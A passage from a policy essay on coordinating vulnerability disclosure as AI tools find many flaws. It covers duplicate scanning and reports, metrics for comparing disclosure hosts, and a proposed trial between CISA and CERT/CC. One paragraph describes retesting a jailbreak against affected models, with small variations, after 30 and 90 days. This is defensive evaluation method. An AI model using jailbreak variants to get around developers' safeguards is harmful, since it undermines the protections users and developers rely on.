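Moussouris objects that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. This is a more serious limit than it first appears, because the share of overlaps the clearinghouse can prevent is smaller than the share of teams that join. If ten teams are scanning a library and six belong to Gold Eagle, only 15 of the 45 possible pairs of teams consist of two members, so it can prevent only a third of the possible overlaps.

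Outside researchers are likely to keep finding the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability information, expects other researchers with AI tools to find and report many of the flaws still in Anthropic's queue. Duplicates are hard to avoid even within one organisation. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws, partly because many duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

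Preventing duplicate reports is a more promising aim than preventing duplicate scans. A coordinator can merge reports from people who don't know of one another, as long as they all report to it, and send the maintainer one message instead of five. This saves time for maintainers, who have little to spare. Duplicate scans mostly waste computing power, but they have some value. If two teams independently find the same flaw within a month, an attacker with a similar model probably can too, so the coordinator has reason to prioritize it.

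### Measurements for comparing hosts

Moussouris's proposed baseline, which would also track how often bugs recur, would not be enough to compare hosts, because the number of reports and the quality of AI-written patches are changing at the same time as the host. Each host would need to publish the same measurements for the same period:

- **Time to notice:** days from receiving a report to telling the supplier, which shows delays inside the coordinator.
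- **Share fixed:** the percentage of confirmed flaws with a released fix 45, 90 and 180 days after the supplier was told, counting the flaws that are still open.
- **Share installed:** the percentage of affected systems running the fix 30 days after its release, estimated from internet scans or suppliers' update records.
- **Early exposure:** the percentage of cases in which details leaked or attacks began before the agreed publication date.
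- **Duplicate notices:** how many separate reports a maintainer received for each distinct flaw.
- **Recurrence:** how often a fix failed or the same flaw came back within a year.

Any measure of how quickly flaws are fixed has to include those still open, because an average over completed repairs alone can be very misleading. If suppliers fix 20 of 100 flaws in two weeks and leave the other 80 open for a year, the average for completed repairs is two weeks. Anthropic's statement in May that serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch has this problem, since maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported.

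For a jailbreak, which may have no patch or version number, the host could rerun the attack on every affected model after 30 and 90 days and publish how many are still vulnerable. It would also need to try small variations of the attack, so that a developer couldn't pass by blocking one exact prompt.

Hosts would also have to compare similar cases. The fairest way would be to ask finders who have no preference to accept random assignment to, say, CISA or CERT/CC. If one host got 12% of flaws fixed within 90 days and another got 20%, about 330 cases each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The trial would need somewhat more if several flaws came from the same project, because their fixes would depend on the same maintainer. Anthropic alone has reported enough flaws to fill such a trial many times over. The trial should exclude urgent cases.

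CISA's move to its own platform offers an easier test. If repair times improve more for CISA's cases than for CERT/CC's over the same months, the new host may be part of the reason. CISA's loss of experienced staff could hide an improvement, and the two organisations may start to attract different kinds of cases. But both already have the dates needed from before and after the move, and they could publish the totals without revealing any unfixed flaws.
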